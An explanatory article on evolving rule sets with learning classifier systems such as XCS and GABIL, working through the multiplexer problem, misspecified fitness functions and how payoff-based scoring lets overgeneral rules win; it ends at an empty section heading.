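# Evolving rule sets: how the fitness function shapes what is found, and what happens when it is wrong

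## What does it mean to evolve a set of rules?

An evolutionary search is a computer procedure that starts from a population of candidate solutions, usually random ones, scores each, and makes new candidates by altering and recombining those that scored well. When the candidates are IF-THEN rules, the result is a rule set, a group of rules that together give an answer for every input. A bank, for example, might want rules that sort loan applicants into good and bad credit risks by age, income and savings. Instead of writing the rules by hand, the designer writes a *fitness function*, the formula that scores each candidate, and fixes it before the search begins. The rules that survive are the ones that score well under this formula, and they may not be the ones the designer had in mind.

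### Rules and conditions

A rule pairs a condition on the input with an output, as in "IF the sign is red AND has eight sides THEN it is a stop sign". Older papers call such a rule a "classifier", and the programs that learn them "learning classifier systems". In the simplest form, the input is a string of binary digits, and the condition is a string of the same length over the symbols 0, 1 and #. A 0 or 1 matches only the same digit in the same position of the input, and a # matches either digit. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) gives the example of `1#1`, which matches 111 and 101. With the output written after a colon, `1#1:0` means "if the first and third digits are 1, answer 0".

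Each # doubles the number of inputs that a condition matches. This lets a rule generalise, because one short statement covers many situations, including some that the search may never have tried. But it can also make a rule *overgeneral*, meaning that its condition is so wide that its answer is right for some of the inputs it matches and wrong for others.

Since a rule applies only where its condition matches, most problems need several rules. When two matching rules disagree, the system needs a way to choose, such as a vote that gives more weight to rules with better records. A rule set may also include a default answer for inputs that no rule matches.

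### The six-bit multiplexer

The 6-bit multiplexer is a small problem that illustrates all of this. Its input is six binary digits. The first two are an address, the other four are data, and the right answer is the data bit at that address. Addresses count from zero, so 00 picks the first data bit and 11 the fourth. For the input 101101, the address 10 picks the third of the data bits 1101, so the answer is 0. *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search* (Kovacs and Kerber, 2004) describes this problem as the most widely used test in research on learning classifier systems.

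There are 64 possible inputs, and eight rules answer all of them correctly:

| Address | Data bit that counts | Rule for answer 0 | Rule for answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | first | `000###:0` | `001###:1` |
| 01 | second | `01#0##:0` | `01#1##:1` |
| 10 | third | `10##0#:0` | `10##1#:1` |
| 11 | fourth | `11###0:0` | `11###1:1` |

Each rule fixes three bits (the two address bits and the data bit they select) and leaves the other three open, so it matches eight inputs. Because the eight rules do not overlap, together they cover all 64 inputs. No smaller set of always-right rules can do this, since a rule must fix at least three bits to be always right. With a default answer of 0, however, only the four rules that answer 1 are needed.

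With three symbols in six positions and two possible outputs, there are 3⁶ × 2 = 1,458 possible rules. Of these, 290 are right on every input they match and another 290 are wrong on every one. The remaining 878 are overgeneral, meaning they are right on some of the inputs they match and wrong on others. For example, `0#1###:1` matches sixteen inputs. It is right on all eight with address 00, where the first data bit determines the answer, and on half of the eight with address 01, where that bit is irrelevant. The rule is therefore right on twelve of the sixteen inputs, even though it ignores the second address bit.

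A computer can quickly check 1,458 rules one by one, but checking every set of eight is much harder because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ of them. A multiplexer with *k* address bits has 2ᵏ data bits, so the possible input lengths are 3, 6, 11, 20, 37, 70 and so on. There are 354,294 possible rules at 11 bits and almost seven billion at 20 bits.

### The loop of variation, scoring and selection

An evolutionary search tests only some of the possibilities. It generates a starting population at random and scores every candidate. It then picks parents, with better odds for those that scored higher, and makes offspring from them. The offspring replace some of the existing candidates, usually weak ones, and the cycle repeats until a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

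Offspring differ from their parents through mutation and crossover. Mutation changes a symbol at random. For example, changing the first # in `0#1###:1` to a 0 gives `001###:1`, one of the eight rules in the table. Crossover cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the ends. The rules `00#1##:1` and `1#1###:1` are each right on exactly half the inputs they match, no better than chance. Cutting both after the second symbol and joining the front of the first to the back of the second also gives `001###:1`, which is never wrong. Most crossovers produce nothing so useful, and the search relies on the scoring step to discard the failures.

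The main reason to use an evolutionary search is that many scores have no usable gradient. Training a neural network usually means calculating how the score would change if each weight moved by a tiny amount, then moving every weight in the direction that helps. This doesn't work for a rule, because its symbols can't change by tiny amounts. Replacing the first # in `0#1###:1` with a 0 raises the share of right answers from 75% to 100%, while replacing it with a 1 lowers the share to 50%. Scores from a simulator or a suite of pass-or-fail checks have the same problem, since a small edit may change nothing or break everything. An evolutionary search can work with any of these scores because it only needs a number for each candidate.

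An evolutionary search must score many candidates, and in most practical applications the scoring takes up most of the computing time. Breeding does not help on every problem. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, all search strategies do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so an evolutionary search can outperform others only where good candidates tend to resemble other good candidates. Suppose the fitness function gave 1 to a complete solution of the multiplexer and 0 to anything less. Without partial credit, almost every rule set would score 0, there would be no basis for preferring one parent to another, and the search would amount to guessing.

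Even with partial credit, a good final result does not prove that breeding found the good rules. Kovacs and Kerber tested this on XCS, a rule-learning system that Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995. They gave it 400 random rules for the 6-bit multiplexer and switched off the genetic search. XCS could still track how accurate each rule was and give the accurate ones more weight in the vote. It reached 100% correct answers sooner than it did with genetic search, because there are so few possible rules that 400 random ones already include enough good ones. On the 11-bit version, 800 random rules reached about 86% and 3,200 reached about 98%, while XCS with genetic search reached 100% with 800 rules. The 6-bit multiplexer therefore works well as an example but is a poor test of how well a search finds rules.

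Programs can evolve in the same way. In *genetic programming*, each candidate is a piece of code, the score measures how well it does its job when run, and crossover swaps fragments of code between parents. A program can vary in far more ways than a six-symbol condition, and it can reach a high score in far more ways that the designer did not foresee. More recent searches use a language model to rewrite the parent program, but the rest of the loop is the same.

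### Where the method came from

Alan Turing suggested in 1948 that a simulated evolutionary process could be useful in artificial systems, and by Bull's account Fraser and Box had early versions running on computers by 1957. John Holland at the University of Michigan developed the form that became popular, now called genetic algorithms, and described it in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Grefenstette (1985) reported in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* that interest had spread from Michigan to research centres across the United States. Holland also applied the method to rules. He described the formalism in 1976, and in 1978 he and Judith Reitman presented the first working system, Cognitive System Level 1, or CS-1. Its rules had conditions over 0, 1 and #, and each rule's fitness was the reward it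 was predicted to bring when used. After every ten rewards, CS-1 bred a new rule from two parents and deleted an old one. Holland and Reitman tested it on a maze with seven locations and two possible actions. CS-1 always started in the middle and had to keep going one way until it reached an end, so two general rules were enough, one for each side. A system that had learned this maze learned a larger one faster than a system that started from nothing. In CS-1 every member of the population was a single rule (*single-rule evolution*), whereas in a line of work that began in 1980 every member is a complete rule set (*whole-set evolution*).

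### Goal, target and scoring cases

The phrase "the search optimises for" can refer to several things, which may differ. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants from the result. The *target* is what the fitness function actually rewards. The *scoring cases* are the data or tests on which the search computes the score, and the *evaluator* is the program, simulator, test suite or model that computes it.

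In the multiplexer example, the intended goal is a rule set that answers all 64 inputs correctly. If the designer scores each rule by the number of inputs it answers correctly, the rule `001###:1`, which is never wrong, scores 8. The overgeneral `0#1###:1` scores 12, so a search that breeds from the highest scores will favor it. The formula rewards rules that match many inputs, even if some of their answers are wrong. This is a *misspecified target*, meaning that some candidates can satisfy it without serving the intended goal. Dividing each score by the number of inputs matched removes this fault, since `0#1###:1` then scores 0.75 and `001###:1` scores 1. But `001000:1`, which matches a single input, now also scores 1, so the formula no longer rewards generality. *Specification gaming*, or reward hacking, is the usual name for a candidate reaching a high score in a way that defeats the intended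 goal.

This can happen even when the designer is careful. A fitness function has to describe the goal and also guide the search towards it, and these requirements can conflict. Suppose an engineer wants factory schedules that keep peak electricity use below some limit. A score based only on the highest peak gives no credit for shortening an overload or removing a smaller one, so it provides little guidance. Adding the number of overloads and the length of each to the score gives the search more guidance, but it also changes the target slightly. Depending on how the engineer weights the parts, a schedule with a single severe peak may now score better than one with several trivial peaks.

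The choice of scoring cases can also mislead the search, even when the formula is right. Suppose the search scores rule sets by the share of correct answers, but only on the 32 inputs that end in 0. Whenever the address is 11, the answer is the last bit, which in these cases is always 0. A rule set can replace `11###0:0` and `11###1:1` with the single rule `11####:0` and still get all 32 right, with one rule fewer. On the 32 inputs that end in 1, the same rule set gets 24 right and 8 wrong. The score doesn't reflect these errors because none of the scoring cases end in 1.

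The standard check uses *held-out cases*, which are data or tests that play no part in the search and serve only to check its result. Many papers call these "test data", but the same phrase often means the scoring cases, especially when programs are evolved and scored by the number of tests they pass. Older rule-learning experiments use "testing" in another confusing way. In the procedure that Kovacs and Kerber followed, the system learns on one step and is tested on the next, and "performance" is the share of right answers over the last 50 test steps. Every input comes from the same 64 strings, so a score of 100% shows that the system has mastered those strings, but not whether it can handle unfamiliar ones. By contrast, *Lexicase selection in Learning Classifier Systems* (2019) trained its rules on only part of the data for the 20-bit multiplexer, which has 2²⁰ inputs (a little over a million),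 and reported training and test accuracy separately. One of its methods for choosing parents came close to 100% on the test data, which is evidence that its rules generalise. Because "test data" can have either meaning, it is safer to say "scoring cases" or "held-out cases".

Testing on held-out cases would have exposed `11####:0` at once. It helps much less when the target is misspecified, because the designer normally applies the same formula to the held-out cases. If the score is the number of right answers per rule, `0#1###:1` will tend to beat `001###:1` on those cases too, and the test will not reveal the error.

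## How does the search find rules, step by step?

Before running the loop of variation, scoring and selection, the designer must decide whether a candidate is a complete rule set or a single rule. In whole-set evolution the result is the best candidate at the end, while in single-rule evolution it is the whole population. Most papers, including *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (Shoeleh, Majd and colleagues, 2015), call these the Pittsburgh and Michigan approaches respectively. The names come from the university where Stephen Smith and Kenneth De Jong worked on whole-set evolution and from Holland's university.

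### Whole-set evolution: LS-1 and GABIL

Smith began this line of work in 1980 with a system called LS-1. It stored each rule set as one string of rules, so crossover and mutation could work much as they do in any other genetic algorithm. The sets could differ in length because a designer rarely knows in advance how many rules a problem needs. LS-1 ran each set on the task and gave the whole set a single score, so it didn't need to score rules individually.

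In 1993, De Jong, William Spears and Diana Gordon described GABIL, a simpler system that learns to classify examples. A rule's condition has one bit for each possible value of each feature, and the bit is 1 if the rule accepts that value. If a loan applicant's savings can be low, medium or high, 110 means "low or medium", and 111 means that the rule ignores savings. A multiplexer digit needs two bits, where 10 accepts only a 0, 01 accepts only a 1, and 11 accepts either, like #. The condition `001###` therefore becomes 10 10 01 11 11 11.

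Mutation in GABIL flips a bit. For example, flipping the last bit of the second pair turns `001###` into `0#1###`. Crossover swaps segments between two rule sets. The cuts may fall in different rules of the two parents, but they must be the same distance from the start of a rule so that the pieces join into whole rules. A child can therefore have more or fewer rules than either parent.

One generation on the 6-bit multiplexer shows what these operations achieve. Suppose the default answer is 0 and the two parents are {`001###:1`, `01#1##:1`} and {`10##1#:1`, `11###1:1`}. An empty rule set outputs 0 for every input and is right on 32 of the 64. Each of the four rules corrects eight of the remaining 32, so each parent, with two rules, scores 48.

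If crossover cuts only between rules, each parent offers three places to cut: before, between and after its two rules. That makes nine combinations.

| Rules in the two children | Combinations out of nine | Scores of the two children |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 3 | 48 and 48 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 56 and 40 |
| 4 and 0 | 2 | 64 and 32 |

The two children's scores always add up to 96, the same as their parents' scores. This kind of crossover makes no new rules and leaves the average score unchanged, but it spreads the scores out. Selection then produces the improvement by favouring the child with all four rules over the child with none.

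Cuts inside a rule produce worse children here. If both cuts fall after the second symbol of the first rule, the children are {`00##1#:1`, `11###1:1`} and {`101###:1`, `01#1##:1`}. Each child has a rule that checks the wrong data bit for its address and is right only half the time, and both children score 40.

Mutation can also lower a set's score, and the effect of changing a rule depends on the other rules in the set. Widening `001###:1` to `0#1###:1` in the first parent lowers its score from 48 to 44. If the rule were alone, the same change would not affect the score. A set that contains only `001###:1` scores 40, and so does a set that contains only `0#1###:1`, because the wider rule gets four more inputs right and four more wrong. In the first parent, however, `01#1##:1` already gets right the four inputs that the wider rule would have gained, so the change only adds errors.

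The search then selects which rule sets breed. GABIL scores each set by squaring its percentage of right answers, which widens the gap between good and bad sets. For example, a population of four might contain the complete child (64 right answers), an unchanged parent (48), the mutated parent (44) and the empty set (32). Selecting in proportion to the number of right answers would give the complete child 34% of the breeding places and the empty set 17%. With squared scores, they get 44% and 11%.

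### Single-rule evolution: one cycle of XCS

Wilson's XCS, by contrast, takes one input at a time, gives an answer, receives a payoff (usually 1,000 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one) and adjusts the rules responsible. According to *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (Stein, Maier and colleagues, 2020), each rule has a condition, an answer, a predicted payoff, an estimate of how far that prediction tends to be off, and a fitness. It also has a few counters, such as how many updates it has received and how many copies of it exist.

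Suppose that the input is 101101, for which the right answer is 0. XCS first collects every rule whose condition matches, whatever its answer. This is the *match set*. It might contain these four rules, with invented but plausible values:

| Rule | Predicted payoff | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| `10##0#:0` | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| `1###0#:0` | 750 | 0.1 |
| `10##0#:1` | 0 | 0.8 |
| `1####1:1` | 750 | 0.1 |

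The two rules with low fitness are overgeneral, and each is right on 12 of the 16 inputs it matches. The rule `10##0#:1` always gives the wrong answer, but it correctly predicts a payoff of 0. XCS is designed to keep such rules. As Bull explains, it is meant to build a complete map of the payoff for every answer in every situation, and a rule's fitness depends on how accurately it predicts its payoff, whether high or low.

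For each possible answer, XCS averages the predictions of the rules that propose it, weighted by fitness. The average for answer 0 is (1,000 × 0.8 + 750 × 0.1) / 0.9, or about 972, and the average for answer 1 is about 83. To get the most reward, XCS picks the answer with the higher average. While it is learning, it often picks an answer at random (usually on half of the trials), because it gets no reward data for an answer it never picks. The rules in the match set that propose the chosen answer form the *action set*.

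If XCS chooses answer 0, it receives a payoff of 1,000 and moves the predictions of both rules in the action set a fixed fraction of the way towards that payoff. With a fraction of 0.2, the prediction of `1###0#:0` rises from 750 to 800. If the next input it matches is 110001 and XCS again answers 0, the payoff is 0 and the prediction drops to 640. The prediction keeps swinging like this, so the rule's error never settles near zero, whereas the error of `10##0#:0` does. After each prediction update, XCS updates each rule's fitness according to its accuracy relative to the rest of the action set.

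When no rule matches the input, XCS creates one, a step known as *covering*. It copies the input, replaces some of the digits with #, and attaches a random answer. For 101101, this might give `1#110#:0`. Every rule made this way therefore matches at least one input that has occurred, which matters when most possible inputs never occur.

The search has trouble if rules contain too few # symbols or too many. With a one-in-three chance of a # at each position, a covering rule for the 20-bit multiplexer matches only about one input in 3,300 on average, so 2,000 such rules could hardly cover more than 60% of the inputs. XCS would keep making new rules, and to make room it would delete old ones, often before it had tested them. With too many # symbols, nearly every rule may be overgeneral, and the search has little basis for choosing among rules that all look about equally bad. Bull reports that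 Butz and colleagues identified a potential conflict for XCS between making rules general enough to cover the inputs and making them specific enough for the search to tell better rules from worse.

XCS runs the genetic search on an action set when the average time since the search last ran on its members exceeds a threshold. It picks two parents by fitness, copies them, and applies crossover and mutation to the copies. In the example, changing the first # of `1###0#:0` to a 0 would give `10##0#:0`, which repairs the rule. The offspring join the population, and their parents stay in it. According to Bull, Wilson's 1995 version ran the genetic search on the match set, and Wilson moved it to the action set in 1998.

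If the population is now over its limit, XCS deletes rules, choosing from the whole population. Rules that usually appear in large action sets are more likely to be deleted, and in many versions, so are rules with low fitness.

The remaining step, *subsumption*, removes redundant narrow rules. Shoeleh and colleagues describe two forms of it. When breeding produces a new rule, XCS looks for an existing rule that is accurate, has enough experience and matches everything the new rule matches. If it finds one, it discards the new rule and adds one to the existing rule's count of copies. XCS can also make the same comparison among the rules of an action set. For example, `10##0#:0` would absorb `101#0#:0`, which gives the same answer on half as many inputs.

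A rule must have enough experience before it can subsume others, because an overgeneral rule can look perfect for a while and subsume accurate ones before its errors show. A typical threshold is 50 updates. A rule that is wrong on a quarter of its inputs has almost no chance of handling 50 random cases without a mistake, but a rule that is wrong on one input in a hundred will do so about 60% of the time. Subsumption can therefore delete the narrow rules that handle rare exceptions.

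### Why many different rules survive

A plain genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with copies of one winner. This is fine when the winner is a complete solution, but it is a serious problem when the solution needs many different rules. Holland and Reitman's CS-1 had this problem because it chose parents from all the rules with the same action, even when those rules applied to very different situations. According to Bull, the genetic search tended to converge on a single very general rule, and CS-1 had difficulty maintaining more than a few rules. Its two pools, one for each action, were enough for its two-rule maze, but the multiplexer needs four rules for each answer.

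When all rules with the same answer compete in one pool, good rules can be lost by chance, and crossing two good rules can produce bad ones. Suppose that `001###:1` and `11###1:1` are equally good. Breeding and deletion are partly random, so the number of copies of each rule drifts up and down. Nothing pulls the numbers back towards an even split, and a rule that reaches zero copies is gone. Crossing the two rules after the second symbol gives `00###1:1` and `111###:1`, which are both right only half the time.

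Breeding only within the action set deals with both problems. All parents in an action set match the current input, so their children match it too. Crossover never combines rules for different addresses, and `001###:1` competes to become a parent only with rules that match the same input. Each address appears in a quarter of the inputs, so the rules for each address breed regularly, however well the other rules are doing.

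XCS deletes rules from across the whole population. A group that has grown too large loses rules more often, and its places go to smaller groups. The complete map of the 6-bit multiplexer needs sixteen rules, eight that are always right and their eight always-wrong counterparts. If XCS has room for 400 rules and divides it evenly among these sixteen, each can have about 25 copies, so chance is unlikely to wipe any of them out.

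However, XCS would never make the earlier cross between `00#1##:1` and `1#1###:1`, which gave a perfect rule, because no input matches both parents. Also, if a kind of input turns up once in ten thousand cases, its rules seldom breed, and XCS may delete them before they have been tested on enough cases to measure how good they are.

### Credit, cost and readability

The two designs differ most in how they assign credit. A score for the whole set reflects how the rules work together, and it can directly measure what the designer cares about, such as the share of right answers. But it gives little information about individual rules. Adding `0011##:1` to the complete four-rule set changes none of its answers, because `001###:1` already covers the same inputs, so a useless rule can survive for many generations unless the score penalizes size. A perfect rule in a set of bad ones will probably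 be discarded with them.

XCS keeps a separate record for each rule, so it can preserve a good rule even when the rules around it are bad. But it selects rules only on their own records, never on how well the population performs as a whole. The designer has to trust that individually good rules will form a good rule set. On the multiplexer they do, because of the balancing effects of breeding and deletion.

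Delayed rewards make it harder for XCS to assign credit to its rules. In a maze, for example, the reward comes only at the end. XCS passes credit back one step at a time. It updates the rules that acted on the previous step, using the reward that followed plus a discounted share of the highest reward it now predicts. This works poorly over a long route. Stein and colleagues gave XCS a memory of past experiences and replayed random samples of them so that it could learn from them again. On tasks with an immediate reward, XCS then needed far fewer new experiences. On tasks that require a long chain of actions, they found that replay might make the existing difficulties worse.

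Both designs spend most of their computing time comparing conditions with inputs. With 5,400 scoring cases, a population of 100 sets with 20 rules each needs up to 10.8 million comparisons per generation. XCS with 2,000 rules needs the same number for one pass through the cases. But whole-set evolution can breed only after it has scored the sets on a reasonable sample of cases, while XCS breeds as the cases arrive. This makes XCS the natural choice for a stream of data, and whole-set evolution easier to run when all the cases are available at the start.

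Whole-set evolution usually gives the more readable result, because its best candidate is already a finished rule set and is often short. A population of single rules also contains near-duplicates, new rules that the system has hardly tested, and rules that will soon be deleted. In *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited*, Shiraishi, Hayamizu and Hashiyama (2023) trained several systems on a two-input checkerboard pattern that a modest number of rectangles can describe exactly. UCS, a version of XCS for problems where the right answer is available during training, reached about 98% accuracy with an average of 2,962 rules. Each rule is easy to read on its own, but few people would read the whole set.

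### Rule learning in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on single-rule evolution keeps the cycle of XCS and changes what a rule can express. Real data are seldom binary, so a modern condition is typically a list of intervals with sharp limits, such as "age between 30 and 45 AND income between 20,000 and 35,000". A *fuzzy* rule instead matches to a degree between 0 and 1, which falls towards the edges of the interval. Neither form is best on every problem. Fuzzy-UCS, which gives UCS fuzzy rules, did better than UCS on only 8 of 20 real datasets in its original tests. In 2023, Shiraishi and colleagues therefore let evolution choose between sharp and fuzzy limits for every input of every rule. On held-out cases, their system was significantly better than plain UCS on 11 of 20 datasets and worse on one.

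*Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (Shiraishi, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea with a system called β4-UCS. Four numbers per input determine where a rule applies and how its edges fade, so its shape can range from a sharp-sided box to a lopsided bell. New rules start as boxes, and mutation can reshape them. An optional step turns accurate fuzzy rules back into boxes, one input at a time, to keep them readable. The study compared ten forms of rule on 25 datasets. With the optional step, β4-UCS had the best average rank for accuracy on held-out cases, and it was significantly worse than another form in 7 of 225 comparisons.

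Part of that lead comes from faster learning. On a version of the 20-bit multiplexer with real-valued inputs, β4-UCS reached 96% after 50 passes through the data, while UCS with ordinary intervals reached 55%. After 300 passes, both were above 97%. Each pass takes β4-UCS almost twice as long, but it needs so many fewer passes that the extra time is worthwhile.

Comparing against methods from outside the field is a harder test. The same study included Random Forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by vote; XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors; and a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary between classes. All three used their default settings. The table gives the average rank over the 25 datasets and the accuracy on held-out cases for four of those datasets, with β4-UCS trained for 200 passes.

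| | β4-UCS | Random Forest | XGBoost | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (lower is better; five entries) | 3.00 | 2.12 | 2.70 | 3.42 |
| 20-input multiplexer (artificial) | 97.5% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 58.1% |
| Checkerboard (artificial) | 86.4% | 76.9% | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| Soybean disease | 69.8% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| Horse colic | 74.2% | 84.3% | 84.4% | 83.9% |

The fifth entry in the ranking is β4-UCS with only 50 passes. Shiraishi and colleagues report no significant overall difference between β4-UCS and any of the three outside methods, but this understates Random Forest's advantage. The test only just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.059), and Random Forest was significantly better on 11 datasets and worse on two. Both losses were on artificial problems of a kind researchers use to test rule learners. On the 20 real datasets, it won nine comparisons and lost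 none. The soybean and horse colic data also have the largest shares of missing values in the collection, which may partly explain the large gaps there.

The case for β4-UCS therefore depends heavily on how readable its rules are. One rule quoted in the study assigns a wine to class 1 if the alkalinity of its ash is between 28.35 and 28.66 and its nonflavanoid phenols are between 0.240 and 0.660. The rule is easy to read, but the first interval is so narrow that the rule probably applies to few of the 178 wines in the data, and the prediction for any one wine comes from a weighted vote of all the experienced rules that match it.

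Other work makes the THEN part more powerful. XCSF (Wilson, 2002) predicts numbers, and each of its rules contains a small linear formula that holds within the rule's box. *X-KAN* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2025) replaces the formula with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a neural network that learns a curve for each connection. Evolution sets the boxes, and gradient training fits a network to the data inside each one. After the search, a clean-up step keeps only the fittest matching rule for each scoring case, which removes up to 72% of the rules with no loss of accuracy.

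On all eight problems in the study, X-KAN had a lower error on held-out cases than XCSF, a single KAN and a standard neural network. Compared with the single KAN, it reduced the average error from 0.446 to 0.127 on a strongly curved test function, but only from 0.087 to 0.079 on data from a power plant. X-KAN used 7.2 rules on average, each containing a whole network. The extra parameters alone don't explain its lower error, because X-KAN also beat a single KAN widened to the same total size.

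The main comparison may well understate what the single networks can do, because they had only ten passes of training. The study also did not include Random Forest or XGBoost. X-KAN took about seven times as long to run as a single KAN, and its short list of rules is less readable than it looks. The IF part of each rule is a plain condition for where it applies, but the THEN part is a neural network.

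In September 2026 the same team addressed a more basic limit, the number of rules needed to cover the input space with boxes. If each of *n* inputs must be divided into *m* parts, that number may be *m*ⁿ, or a million for six inputs with ten parts each. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2026) describes a system, KACS, that avoids this by giving each rule only one input. KACS relies on a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and compositions of functions of one variable. It evolves a separate small rule set for each of those one-variable functions. The total is *m*(2*n*² + 3*n* + 1) rules, or 910 in the example. With only two inputs of ten parts each, KACS needs more rules than boxes would, 150 against 100.

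KACS achieved accuracy competitive with XCSF's in many settings with 2% to 40% of the parameters, under otherwise equal conditions. Shiraishi and colleagues also prove that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some KACS model can approximate it as closely as desired, but this doesn't guarantee that the evolutionary search will find that model. They don't claim that the whole model is easier to understand. Each rule is very simple, but its output passes through sums and further rule sets before the system makes a prediction, so a reader can't work out the prediction from a single rule.

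## What happens when rules are scored by payoff instead of accuracy?

Scoring rules by payoff can lead the search to keep a rule that is wrong half the time and discard the rule that would have corrected it. This can happen when some right answers earn a higher payoff than others. The systems before XCS mostly bred from rules that earned a high payoff, which seems the more natural choice because the designer rewards right answers. XCS instead breeds from rules that predict their payoff accurately, whether that payoff is high or low.

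### Strength, bids and the bucket brigade

Holland's first system, CS-1, partly accounted for accuracy. A rule's fitness was its predicted reward, which the system cut sharply whenever the prediction turned out too high, so a rule whose reward varied ended up with low fitness. In 1980 Holland replaced this with a single number for each rule, its *strength*, which rises and falls like a bank balance. A rule that receives high reward on average becomes strong, even if its reward varies widely. Bull considers this perhaps the most significant change between the two systems.

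In Holland's revised system, all the rules that match the current input make a bid:

bid = *β* × specificity × strength

Here *β* is a constant between 0 and 1, and specificity is the share of the condition's symbols that are not #, so `11##` has a specificity of 0.5. The system draws the winners at random, with better odds for higher bids, and subtracts each winner's bid from its strength. Holland's idea was that a narrow rule could outbid a broad one in the special cases it was made for.

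The payments go in equal shares to the rules that won on the previous step. Any reward from outside goes to the rule that produced the last output. Holland called this scheme the *bucket brigade*, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Suppose a maze takes two moves, each made by a different rule. On the first successful run, the second rule receives the reward of 1,000. It then makes higher bids, which go to the first rule on later runs. Credit therefore spreads back along the route, although the system stores a record of only the previous step.

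The basic bucket brigade does not favor short routes. Once the strengths settle, each rule passes back as much strength as it receives, so the full 1,000 reaches the start of a ten-step route as well as a five-step one. Wilson ran into this problem in 1985 with ANIMAT, a simulated animal that looked for food on a grid. He first dealt with it by having each rule estimate the number of steps left to the food and dividing the rule's strength by that number.

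His next version, the "zeroth-level" classifier system or ZCS (1994), used a discount instead. Like XCS, it forms an action set for each input, and it then updates the total strength *S* of that set:

*S* ← *S* + *β*(*R* + *γS*′ − *S*)

*R* is the reward, *S*′ is the total strength of the next action set, and *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1. Each rule in the current action set loses the fraction *β* of its strength and gains an equal share of the income. Rules that match the input but propose a different answer lose some strength as a tax. With a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1,000 at the end, the first move of a five-step route is worth about 656, and the first move of a ten-step route about 387.

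### How a half-wrong rule wins

A simple problem has two equally common situations, A and B, and two possible answers, 0 and 1. In A the right answer is 1, with a payoff of 1,000. In B the right answer is 0, with a payoff of 300. Wrong answers earn nothing. Each rule pairs a condition (A, B, or # for either situation) with an answer, so there are six possible rules. For now, every rule that proposes the chosen answer receives the full payoff rather than a share of it, and a rule's strength is its average payoff.

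| Rule | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A:1` | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| `A:0` | 0 | – | 0 |
| `B:1` | – | 0 | 0 |
| `B:0` | – | 300 | 300 |
| `#:1` | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| `#:0` | 0 | 300 | 150 |

A system that used `A:1` and `B:0` would earn 650 per input on average. But `#:1` also matches in situation B, where its strength of 500 exceeds the 300 of `B:0`. If the system always follows the strongest matching rule, it outputs 1 everywhere and earns only 500 on average. `#:1` survives its failures in B because its successes in A keep restoring its strength.

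Drawing the winner at random, in proportion to strength, reduces the damage but does not prevent it. Suppose the population contains only `A:1`, `B:0` and `#:1`. The rule `#:1` now loses some of the contests in B, where it would have earned nothing, so its average payoff rises to 600. Since `B:0` has a strength of 300, `#:1` wins two-thirds of the contests in B, and the system earns 550.

Breeding then makes the problem permanent. If the search picks parents in proportion to the strengths in the table, `#:1` produces five offspring for every three from `B:0`. Weak rules are also the most likely to be deleted, and once `B:0` is gone, this population has no rule with the right answer for B.

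The specificity term in Holland's bids does not help. In a one-step problem without taxes, a rule's strength settles where its bid equals its average payoff. Suppose that *β* is 0.1, the correct rule for B is `11##:0`, and the general rule is `1###:1`, which acts equally often in both situations. The correct rule's strength settles at 6,000, and its bid is 0.1 × 0.5 × 6,000 = 300. The general rule's strength settles at 20,000, and its bid is 0.1 × 0.25 × 20,000 = 500. The general rule still wins, and because the search selects parents in proportion to strength, it now has ten offspring for every three from the correct rule.

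### Where unequal payoffs come from

A rule like `#:1` is a *strong overgeneral*, an overgeneral rule that is stronger than a correct rule it competes with. *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* (Kovacs, Worthy and Spears) calls such rules the Achilles' heel of the traditional single-rule systems. They depend on a reward function that gives more reward for right answers in some situations than in others, which *Strength or Accuracy?* (Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues, 2000) calls a biased reward function.

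In the example, if the right answer in B also paid 1,000, `B:0` would have a strength of 1,000 and `#:1` would still have 500. The correct rule would then win in B, and the system would answer every input correctly with the same fitness function and search. When the two situations are equally common, the system goes wrong only if one right answer pays more than twice as much as the other. When A is more common, a smaller difference is enough. With payoffs of 1,000 in A and 300 in B, `#:1` beats `B:0` whenever A makes up more than 30% of the inputs.

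The standard multiplexer rewards every right answer equally, so it does not create strong overgenerals of this kind. This is consistent with the results of BOOLE, a strength-based system Wilson presented in 1987, which learned both the 6-bit and 11-bit versions. Testing a strength-based system only on multiplexers would therefore not have revealed the problem.

An engineer might deliberately set a higher payoff for catching a dangerous fault than a trivial one, hoping that the system will identify dangerous faults more accurately. In a strength-based system, the higher payoff can instead sustain a rule that reports the dangerous fault everywhere.

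In tasks with several steps, discounting makes payoffs unequal even if the designer does not. With a discount of 0.9, the last move before a reward of 1,000 is worth 1,000, and a correct move ten steps from the reward is worth 387. Suppose a general rule makes the right move at the end of the route but walks into a wall ten steps from the reward. Hitting the wall wastes one step, so that move is worth 0.9 × 387, or about 349. If the rule acts equally often in both places, it averages about 674, far more than the 387 earned by the correct rule for the earlier position. Wilson's discount gave short routes the advantage they had lacked, but it also created conditions that favor strong overgenerals. Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, notes that all but trivial sequential tasks have values that are highly biased in this way.

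The 2004 analysis also comes close to isolating the effect of the fitness function. ZCS and XCS differ in several ways, including how they choose parents and which rules they delete, so their results could differ for other reasons. Kovacs therefore compared XCS with SB-XCS, a strength-based counterpart. Strong overgenerals were fit in SB-XCS but not in XCS. He simplified the systems drastically to make the analysis possible, so his results show which rules can win but not how often they do in practice.

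### How XCS measures accuracy

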